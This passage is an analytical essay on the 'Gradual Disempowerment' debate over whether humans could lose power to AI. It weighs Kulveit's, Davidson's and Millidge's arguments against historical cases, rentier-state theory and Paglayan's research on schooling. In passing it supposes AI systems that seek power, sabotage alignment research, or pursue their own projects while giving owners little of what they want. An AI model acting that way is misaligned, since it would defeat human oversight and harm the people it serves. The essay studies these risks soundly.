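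His reasons cover all three systems. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the people who own capital. If they earn wages, competition from new copies may push their pay down to the cost of running them, leaving them little to save. People with money would then decide which culture is profitable to make. Only a few dozen people control the leading states and companies. Truthful AI advisers could warn these people that they were about to lose everything, and because they deal with one another repeatedly, each could punish anyone who broke an agreement to slow down.

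Davidson guesses that a scenario in which all humans lose power even though the technical problem of alignment is solved is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, but he doesn't derive the number. His view of who gains is consistent with rentier state theory, most models of elites, and Carvalho's forecast of rule by a small elite.

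The replies come partly from the paper and partly from the discussion under Davidson's post. One is that rivalry may stop leaders from using the control they have. Competition between states already gives each state a reason to automate. The co-author added that a leader might knowingly choose to be rich and powerful for a hundred years and leave his AI unconstrained afterwards. His rivals would then have to accept similar deals or fall behind. Leaders who wanted to cooperate would also have to agree on how to divide the gains, and no division is obviously correct.

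Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to make decisions too fast and too complex for people to oversee. In the discussion Kulveit went further and argued that AI systems in an institution will serve the institution rather than the person nominally in charge. The British tax office, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from bodies that collected customs for medieval kings. Those kings had a large say in the duties and could spend the money, while the present king has almost no say in either. If government AI served a president personally, Kulveit wrote, the country would become a dictatorship, which both state and citizens would resist. If it served the state, people might end up merely approving its decisions.

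Davidson asked why officials wouldn't notice this and change the AI's goals, and why an AI that served the state wouldn't pursue the state's official aims, which include protecting its people. Kulveit's comparison also has a gap, because the king lost control of the tax office to other people, namely ministers and Parliament.

The remaining reply is that AI could change what the elite wants. Kulveit gave the example of Elon Musk. He believes anonymous online accounts can influence Musk's thinking even though the people who run them have almost no money. Davidson answered that an idea harmful enough to ruin Musk would also take away his influence. Another commenter compared AI-made culture with the work of Voltaire, which the court of Louis XVI read although he opposed its privileges. The aristocrats might have preferred an equally witty writer who flattered them, but none existed. AI could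 supply one cheaply, so a small group that wanted to defend human control could probably afford to make its case as entertaining as the opposing one.

### Lords and industrialists

Some elites have lost power to a new economy, though none has lost it to machines. In *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, an essay that the disempowerment paper cites, the AI researcher Beren Millidge asks why Europe's landed aristocracy lost its position during the Industrial Revolution. The aristocracy owned most of the capital and controlled politics, yet within one or two centuries it was a minor force.

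Millidge gives several reasons. Factories and railways were new kinds of capital, and owning a lot of land did not guarantee a share in them. Landowners couldn't invest in everything, because much of the growth came from new firms that financed expansion from their own profits. Landowners also didn't know what a site was worth to a factory owner, so they couldn't charge him that much. Those who did invest had less influence over a firm than its managers. Millidge expects human owners to have all these problems in an AI economy, where managers would be faster and better informed than the owners.

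Millidge calculates that if owners lose 1 per cent of their share to newcomers in each round of growth, they keep about half of it after 69 rounds. If they lose 50 per cent a round, which he thinks is nearer the historical rate, they keep less than 1 per cent of it after seven. This disempowerment is relative, since they may become much richer throughout as the economy grows.

The calculation assumes that people never regain any of the share they lose. Suppose people lose 1 per cent of their share each round but recover 4 per cent of the AI systems' share through taxes. The human share then settles at 80 per cent instead of approaching zero. But the state has to keep collecting the tax, so this remedy shifts the burden to the state in the way Kulveit and colleagues describe.

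Economists had studied this puzzle before. In *Social Class and the Spirit of Capitalism* (2005), Doepke and Zilibotti wrote that standard theories of wealth inequality can't explain why aristocrats failed to lead industrialisation and profit from it. Their explanation, in *Occupational Choice and the Spirit of Capitalism* (2008), is that parents teach children the attitudes that are useful in their class. Craftsmen and merchants taught patience and hard work, while families who lived on rent taught a refined taste for leisure. When industry began to reward patience, the middle classes were prepared to benefit. So economists already had a theory in which a propertied elite loses its dominance without being conquered, although it loses to other people.

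The historical record supports Millidge less than he suggests. According to Macmillan's *The British Aristocracy*, a textbook chapter, a few thousand families still owned more than half of Britain's cultivated land in the mid-nineteenth century, and landowners dominated Parliament for most of that century. Bond and Morton's *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018* examined the estates hereditary peers left and found that their wealth began to decline only after the First World War. A fortune that stays the same while the economy grows still shrinks in relative terms, so Millidge may be right about the earlier period. But Bond and Morton also found that the peers' share of wealth fell along with that of the rich in general, so something other than competition from industrialists probably explains much of the later loss.

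Kings are a weaker precedent. David Duvenaud told Wiblin that monarchs once owned everything and somehow ended up as figureheads. A commenter on Davidson's post objected that this involved a lot of bloodshed. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, James II was deposed, and later British kings gave up their remaining powers knowing what had happened to the others. If this is how rulers lose power, the AI version would resemble an ordinary takeover followed by some peaceful surrenders.

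### How obedient the machines are

The best objection to the comparison with aristocrats is in a comment under Millidge's essay. If lords who held half of all capital in 1780 had also had half of all industrialists and half of all workers devoted to enriching them, they would probably have kept their half without needing to understand steam engines. Owners of AI that reliably served their interests would be in the same position. Duvenaud concedes that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people wouldn't keep receiving some small rent forever, though he thinks they would be very vulnerable.

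With AI of that kind, it is hard to see why all owners and rulers would lose control, although nearly everyone else might. If AI instead sought power for itself, owners and rulers could well lose control too, but that is the older fear of a machine rebellion and doesn't require a theory of institutions. The paper's distinctive prediction is plausible mainly for AI that works well and doesn't plot against anyone, but falls short of what its owners would want if they understood what it was doing.

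Davidson takes this case seriously. He imagines about twenty leading AI companies in several rival blocs. To compete, people have to use AI systems that give them a little of what they want and spend over 99 per cent of the resources on worthless projects of their own. People adopt beliefs that excuse this, and companies stop selling AI that would tell them the truth. Davidson finds the story coherent but doubts that the situation would last, because millions of AI researchers could work on the flaw for years while people watched the problem develop. If those AIs failed, they might have sabotaged the work, which again means AI that seeks power, or they might have had no motive to solve the problem. Davidson thinks people would probably notice the lack of motive, but he allows that the flaw might persist.

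The co-author answers that people may know how to build AI that serves them and still not use it, because it performs worse. The dispute therefore depends partly on how much return owners give up by using it. If careful owners, who use it, earn 9 per cent a year and careless ones earn 10, a careful owner takes about 76 years to fall to half of a careless rival's wealth, which leaves time for laws and agreements. If careful owners earn only 5 per cent, it takes about 15 years.

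## What the authors cite, and who ignores whom

Historians have studied how kings and landowners lost power, so their work could have helped both sides in the dispute over elites. The disempowerment paper's bibliography shows which older scholars Kulveit and colleagues consulted, but one has to compare the paper with its sources to see how closely they read those scholars and whether they addressed the disputes that followed.

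### The bibliography

The longer version of the paper, from January 2025, lists about 70 works. Many come from AI research, but Kulveit and colleagues also cite Tilly, Levi, Lipsky, and Beblawi and Luciani on the state; Boyd and Richerson on culture; and Korinek's papers with Stiglitz and with Suh on the economy. They also cite *The Constitution of Society*, in which the British sociologist Anthony Giddens argued that social structures exist only because people keep reproducing them through their actions. A critic therefore can't say that they were unaware of social science.

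The six classic books on this list all appeared between 1980 and 1990. Researchers have since tested and disputed their theories for more than thirty years, but the paper mostly uses the theories without discussing that later work. For example, it applies rentier-state theory to AI without addressing whether oil keeps autocrats in power.

Kulveit and colleagues cite Tilly for the claim that states became more inclusive because they relied on their people, but the same book also describes states that did not follow this pattern. Russia relied on its people as heavily as the Netherlands did but gave them far less. The tsars had few rich merchants to bargain with, so they got their soldiers and grain by helping landlords tie the peasants to the land.

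Tilly's last chapter is closer to the disempowerment argument than the claim cited from him. After 1945, many rulers in poorer countries received weapons and money from the United States or the Soviet Union. Their armies grew strong without the bargains that European rulers had to strike with taxpayers. An army of machines might free a ruler from those bargains in much the same way.

Giddens's book contains a precursor too. He held that any relationship of dependence gives the weaker side some means of influencing the stronger one, and called this the "dialectic of control". This is very close to implicit alignment, so a critic could use one of the paper's own sources as evidence for the charge of repackaging. (Plantation slavery suggests how little that influence can amount to.)

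The bibliography includes no work on principal-agent theory or public choice, and nothing by Acemoglu and Robinson, Marx or Adorno. These gaps matter to the extent that the missing works would have changed the argument.

| Missing work | What it would have changed in the argument |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Robinson | People who have lost nearly everything have more reason to revolt, so automation could strengthen their threat until it also replaces the police and army |
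| Public choice | Officials whose budgets depend on the size of their staff may resist automation |
| Principal-agent theory | Employers have an extra motive to replace people who are hard to monitor |
| Horkheimer and Adorno | Giving people what they want is a weak sign of alignment if the supplier created the want |
| Marx | Little, because he expected capitalism to break down as it ran out of workers |

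The most serious omission is Acemoglu and Robinson, because their model gives a reason to expect the opposite of what the paper predicts. Adding public choice and principal-agent theory would have made the argument more precise without weakening it.

### Schools that teach obedience

Kulveit and colleagues do cite one recent test of a theory of the state, Paglayan's *Education or Indoctrination?* (2022), to support the idea that governments expanded schooling because they depended on their citizens. Paglayan asked why so many undemocratic governments in Europe and Latin America paid for mass primary schooling.

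The disempowerment argument would fit well with two common explanations for the spread of primary schooling, that industry needed workers who shared a language and that armies needed patriotic soldiers. Paglayan thinks both explain part of the history but leave important patterns unexplained. Prussia made schooling compulsory in the countryside before it industrialised. England led the Industrial Revolution but trailed the rest of Europe in primary education. France passed its main school law in 1833, when it was at peace with its neighbours.

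Her own answer is that mass violence frightened elites into using schools to teach obedience. Frederick II of Prussia wanted country children to learn enough religion and morals to keep them from stealing and murdering, but not to learn so much that they ran off to the cities to become clerks.

To test this, Paglayan collected primary enrolment rates for 40 countries between 1828 and 2015 and compared countries that had been through a civil war with those that had not. Twelve of the wars took place under undemocratic governments, in countries where about 20 per cent of children were in primary school just before the war. Within 20 years of the war's outbreak, enrolment there was about 11 percentage points higher than the comparison implied. Banking crises had no such effect, so the result probably doesn't reflect a general response to crises. But something else that happened in the same countries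 at the same time could have raised enrolment, and Paglayan acknowledges that ruling this out requires a strong assumption.

Paglayan therefore looked more closely at Chile. In 1859 rebels from the mining province of Atacama fought the central government, and at first they outnumbered its troops four to one. The government won, passed a national school law the next year and then expanded its schools mainly in Atacama. She estimates that the province would have had about a quarter fewer schools if it had not rebelled.

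Several details count against other explanations. If the government had wanted better-educated miners, it should have built schools as eagerly in neighbouring Coquimbo, which also produced copper and silver. But it added few schools there, where it had easily put down the revolt. If it had wanted to please the rebels, who opposed the Church's role in politics, it would hardly have made the new schools teach Catholic doctrine. The war also hadn't left it with more money to spend, since national revenue fell between 1859 and 1864.

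Paglayan's findings support the disempowerment argument in one respect. Rulers needed people's obedience and could not always get it by force. In France, some members of the National Guard had joined the rebels shortly before the law of 1833. But these rulers responded by trying to change what people wanted or, in the terms of *Gradual Disempowerment*, to align the people with the state.

The article therefore only weakly supports the idea that states serve the citizens they depend on. It fits much better with another argument in the same paper, that one system can influence another in ways that don't serve human values.

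How AI should be expected to affect schooling also depends on why governments pay for it. If they pay for schools to get skilled workers, they should lose interest as machines take over the work, as Drago and Laine predict. If they pay for schools to prevent revolt, they should keep them open for as long as they fear one. They might then stop paying for them only after surveillance and automated police had made revolt hopeless, or after finding a cheaper way to persuade people. Paglayan doesn't claim that the schools made anyone obedient and leaves that question to later research.

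She has since developed the argument in a book, *Raised to Obey* (2024). Review of Democracy's *Is Education Always a Form of Dominance?* (2025) discusses the book and notes that scholars have not reached consensus on the subject.

Her article could also have led Kulveit and colleagues to the most important work missing from their bibliography, Acemoglu and Robinson's account in which autocrats facing revolution choose between repression and concessions. She discusses it on the article's second page and offers indoctrination as a third strategy.

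The source they cite beside Paglayan fits even less well. *Violent conflicts and state capacity* (Babajide, Ahmad and Coleman, 2021) covers armed conflict in 49 countries of sub-Saharan Africa between 2000 and 2015. Conflict reduced state capacity as measured by tax revenue but increased it as measured by military spending. Neither result concerns schools or representation, and a country at war is likely to spend more on its army even if its government is weak.

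### Taxing tokens

Papers that build on *Gradual Disempowerment* can be less careful with political science than the original. The 2026 paper *Position* proposes a percentage tax on AI companies' sales of tokens, the small pieces of text by which they usually bill customers. Only final consumers' use would be taxed, and the revenue would go to the country where people use the AI, so a country with no AI companies or data centres could still collect some.

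Much of the paper draws on economics, and it handles that literature fairly well. It uses Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood's formula for the most a government can raise by taxing labour, as a share of GDP. The limit is L/(1 + εL), where L is the labour share and ε measures how strongly the taxable labour base responds to taxation. If ε is 0.5, a government could raise at most 46 per cent of GDP when the labour share is 60 per cent, and less than 10 per cent when the labour share is 10 per cent.

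The political science takes up one paragraph, which contains the claim about abject poverty in oil states. That claim is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman but has recently been close to the truth for Venezuela, where a 2021 survey led by the Andrés Bello Catholic University estimated that about three quarters of the population lived in extreme poverty. By then, however, Venezuela's oil production had collapsed, so its government did not have plenty of oil money. The paragraph cites one source on rentier states and two works by Acemoglu and co-authors, but none of the main studies that test how oil affects politics.

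The mistake affects the argument because the token-tax paper uses these countries to show that rulers with oil money neglect their people, and Oman's rulers did not.

A new tax on AI could also make governments less dependent on their citizens. The paper responds that governments should pass such taxes before they lose all incentive to do so. But a tax passed early gives later governments money without giving them a reason to spend it on the public.

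Taxing only final consumers might help a little, because the government would then earn nothing from people who can't afford to buy anything. This protection disappears if their money comes from the government. A state that pays someone 20,000 dollars a year gets back less than 2,000 from a 10 per cent tax, even if she spends it all on AI services, so it would save money by not paying her.

The token-tax paper considers only economies in which people are still the main consumers. It sets aside those in which AI systems also consume resources, because they occur only in the most extreme forecasts. Kulveit and colleagues' worst outcomes mostly occur in the economies it sets aside, so the paper repeats their warning but excludes the conditions under which it would be most serious.

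### Peru's guano

Drago and Laine have used the literature on oil states much more thoroughly. When they presented *The Intelligence Curse* online, a reader said he did not believe the standard story of the resource curse. He thought Norway and Congo differ in too many ways for a comparison to prove anything about institutions. Drago and Laine answered with long passages from Karl, Centeno and the historian Frederick Cooper.

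Cooper describes oil states in Africa as "spigot" economies. Export farming involves huge numbers of people, but oil needs few workers, many of them foreign, so whoever controls the spigot collects the money. This is a closer parallel to automation than the usual point about taxes, because the industry can do without most of the population.

Centeno's example is nineteenth-century Peru, which depended on exporting guano, seabird droppings used as fertiliser. The revenue let the government pay its bills with almost no contact with the society it ruled. In 1855 it abolished a tax that had fallen most heavily on the poor, and it borrowed large sums instead of building a modern tax system. A British observer remarked in 1883 that a wise government would have treated the guano money as temporary. Peru's poor at first gained from a government that didn't need their money, which is easy to miss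 if one looks only at what taxpayers lose.

These answers show knowledge of the field, but they don't meet the objection. The reader doubted that anyone had separated the effect of oil from the many other differences between countries. Karl, Cooper and Centeno explain how such income could shape a state, but a plausible explanation may still be wrong. Drago and Laine added that Karl's argument has nearly 5,000 citations, which shows its influence. Haber and Menaldo designed a study to address exactly this doubt, but the answers don't mention that study.

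Another reader complained that the essays put too much weight on slow economic effects, since coups or propaganda might do the damage sooner. The reply was that much basic discussion of AI alignment seems to draw only on technical machine learning and one branch of moral philosophy, and to leave out economics, politics and history. So people who worry about AI also accuse one another of not reading enough social science.

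### Rounding off

Kulveit made a different complaint about readers in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (February 2025). He wrote that intelligent people kept simplifying the argument into a story they already knew. Some also played what he called a shell game, each time moving the hard part of the problem somewhere else. For instance, someone might trust the state to repair the economy without asking what would keep the state acting in people's interests.

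The complaint is fair about anyone who hears the argument as another story of rebellious machines. But it rests on Kulveit's impressions of his conversations, and nearly any objection could count as a flinch. Davidson also translates the argument into a more familiar one, about power concentrating among a few people, and he gives reasons for each step. Sometimes the familiar reading is correct, as when a reader says that the paper's account of lobbying is ordinary public choice theory.

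Kulveit and colleagues also simplified when they described the governments in Paglayan's work, which acted out of fear, as states that invest in the people they need.

In his February 2026 criticism of economic models, Kulveit wrote that he would love to see more than five to ten economists working seriously on the world after AGI and engaging with the debate. He named Korinek as the main example of someone who avoids the usual mistakes. Five to ten looks low if it covers everyone who studies the subject. Restrepo wrote *We Won't be Missed* for a National Bureau of Economic Research volume on transformative AI that alone has more contributors than that. Kulveit may have meant only economists who also argue with AI researchers, but he gave no list.

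He did draw on economists to make his case. He thanked the economist Marek Hudík for comments on a draft and acknowledged that complaints about hidden assumptions were not new, citing Paul Romer's *The Trouble with Macroeconomics* and Dani Rodrik's *Economics Rules*. By then he had read more economics than the 2025 bibliography suggests.

### What reviewers let through

An economist who replied to Kulveit mostly agreed with him and blamed the way journals work. He wrote that reviewers hate unfamiliar set-ups and editors avoid risk, so publishing on transformative AI is "a nightmare". Papers that make a small change to an established model are much easier to publish, he said, but they are probably irrelevant or misleading in the way Kulveit described. This is one person's experience, and reviewers may have had better reasons to reject some of the papers. Still, it could help explain why economists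 have modelled wages after AGI in detail but said little about whether property rights would survive.

Machine-learning conferences have nearly the opposite weakness. *Position*, the conference version of the disempowerment paper, appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, and the token-tax paper followed in 2026. Most of the conference's reviewers work on machine learning. They are open to strange assumptions about what AI might do, but few would know what Paglayan found or how people live in Oman. A political scientist would probably have caught both problems quickly, but might also have asked to have everything about machines that own property removed.

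Some researchers do move between the fields. In July 2025, several of the disempowerment paper's co-authors helped organise a workshop in Vancouver on whether any good form of society could last after AGI. Morgan MacInnes, who wrote *Anarchy as Architect* with Garfinkel and Dafoe, spoke there. That article had by then passed review at a leading journal of international relations. Starting from a question political scientists were already asking may have helped it.
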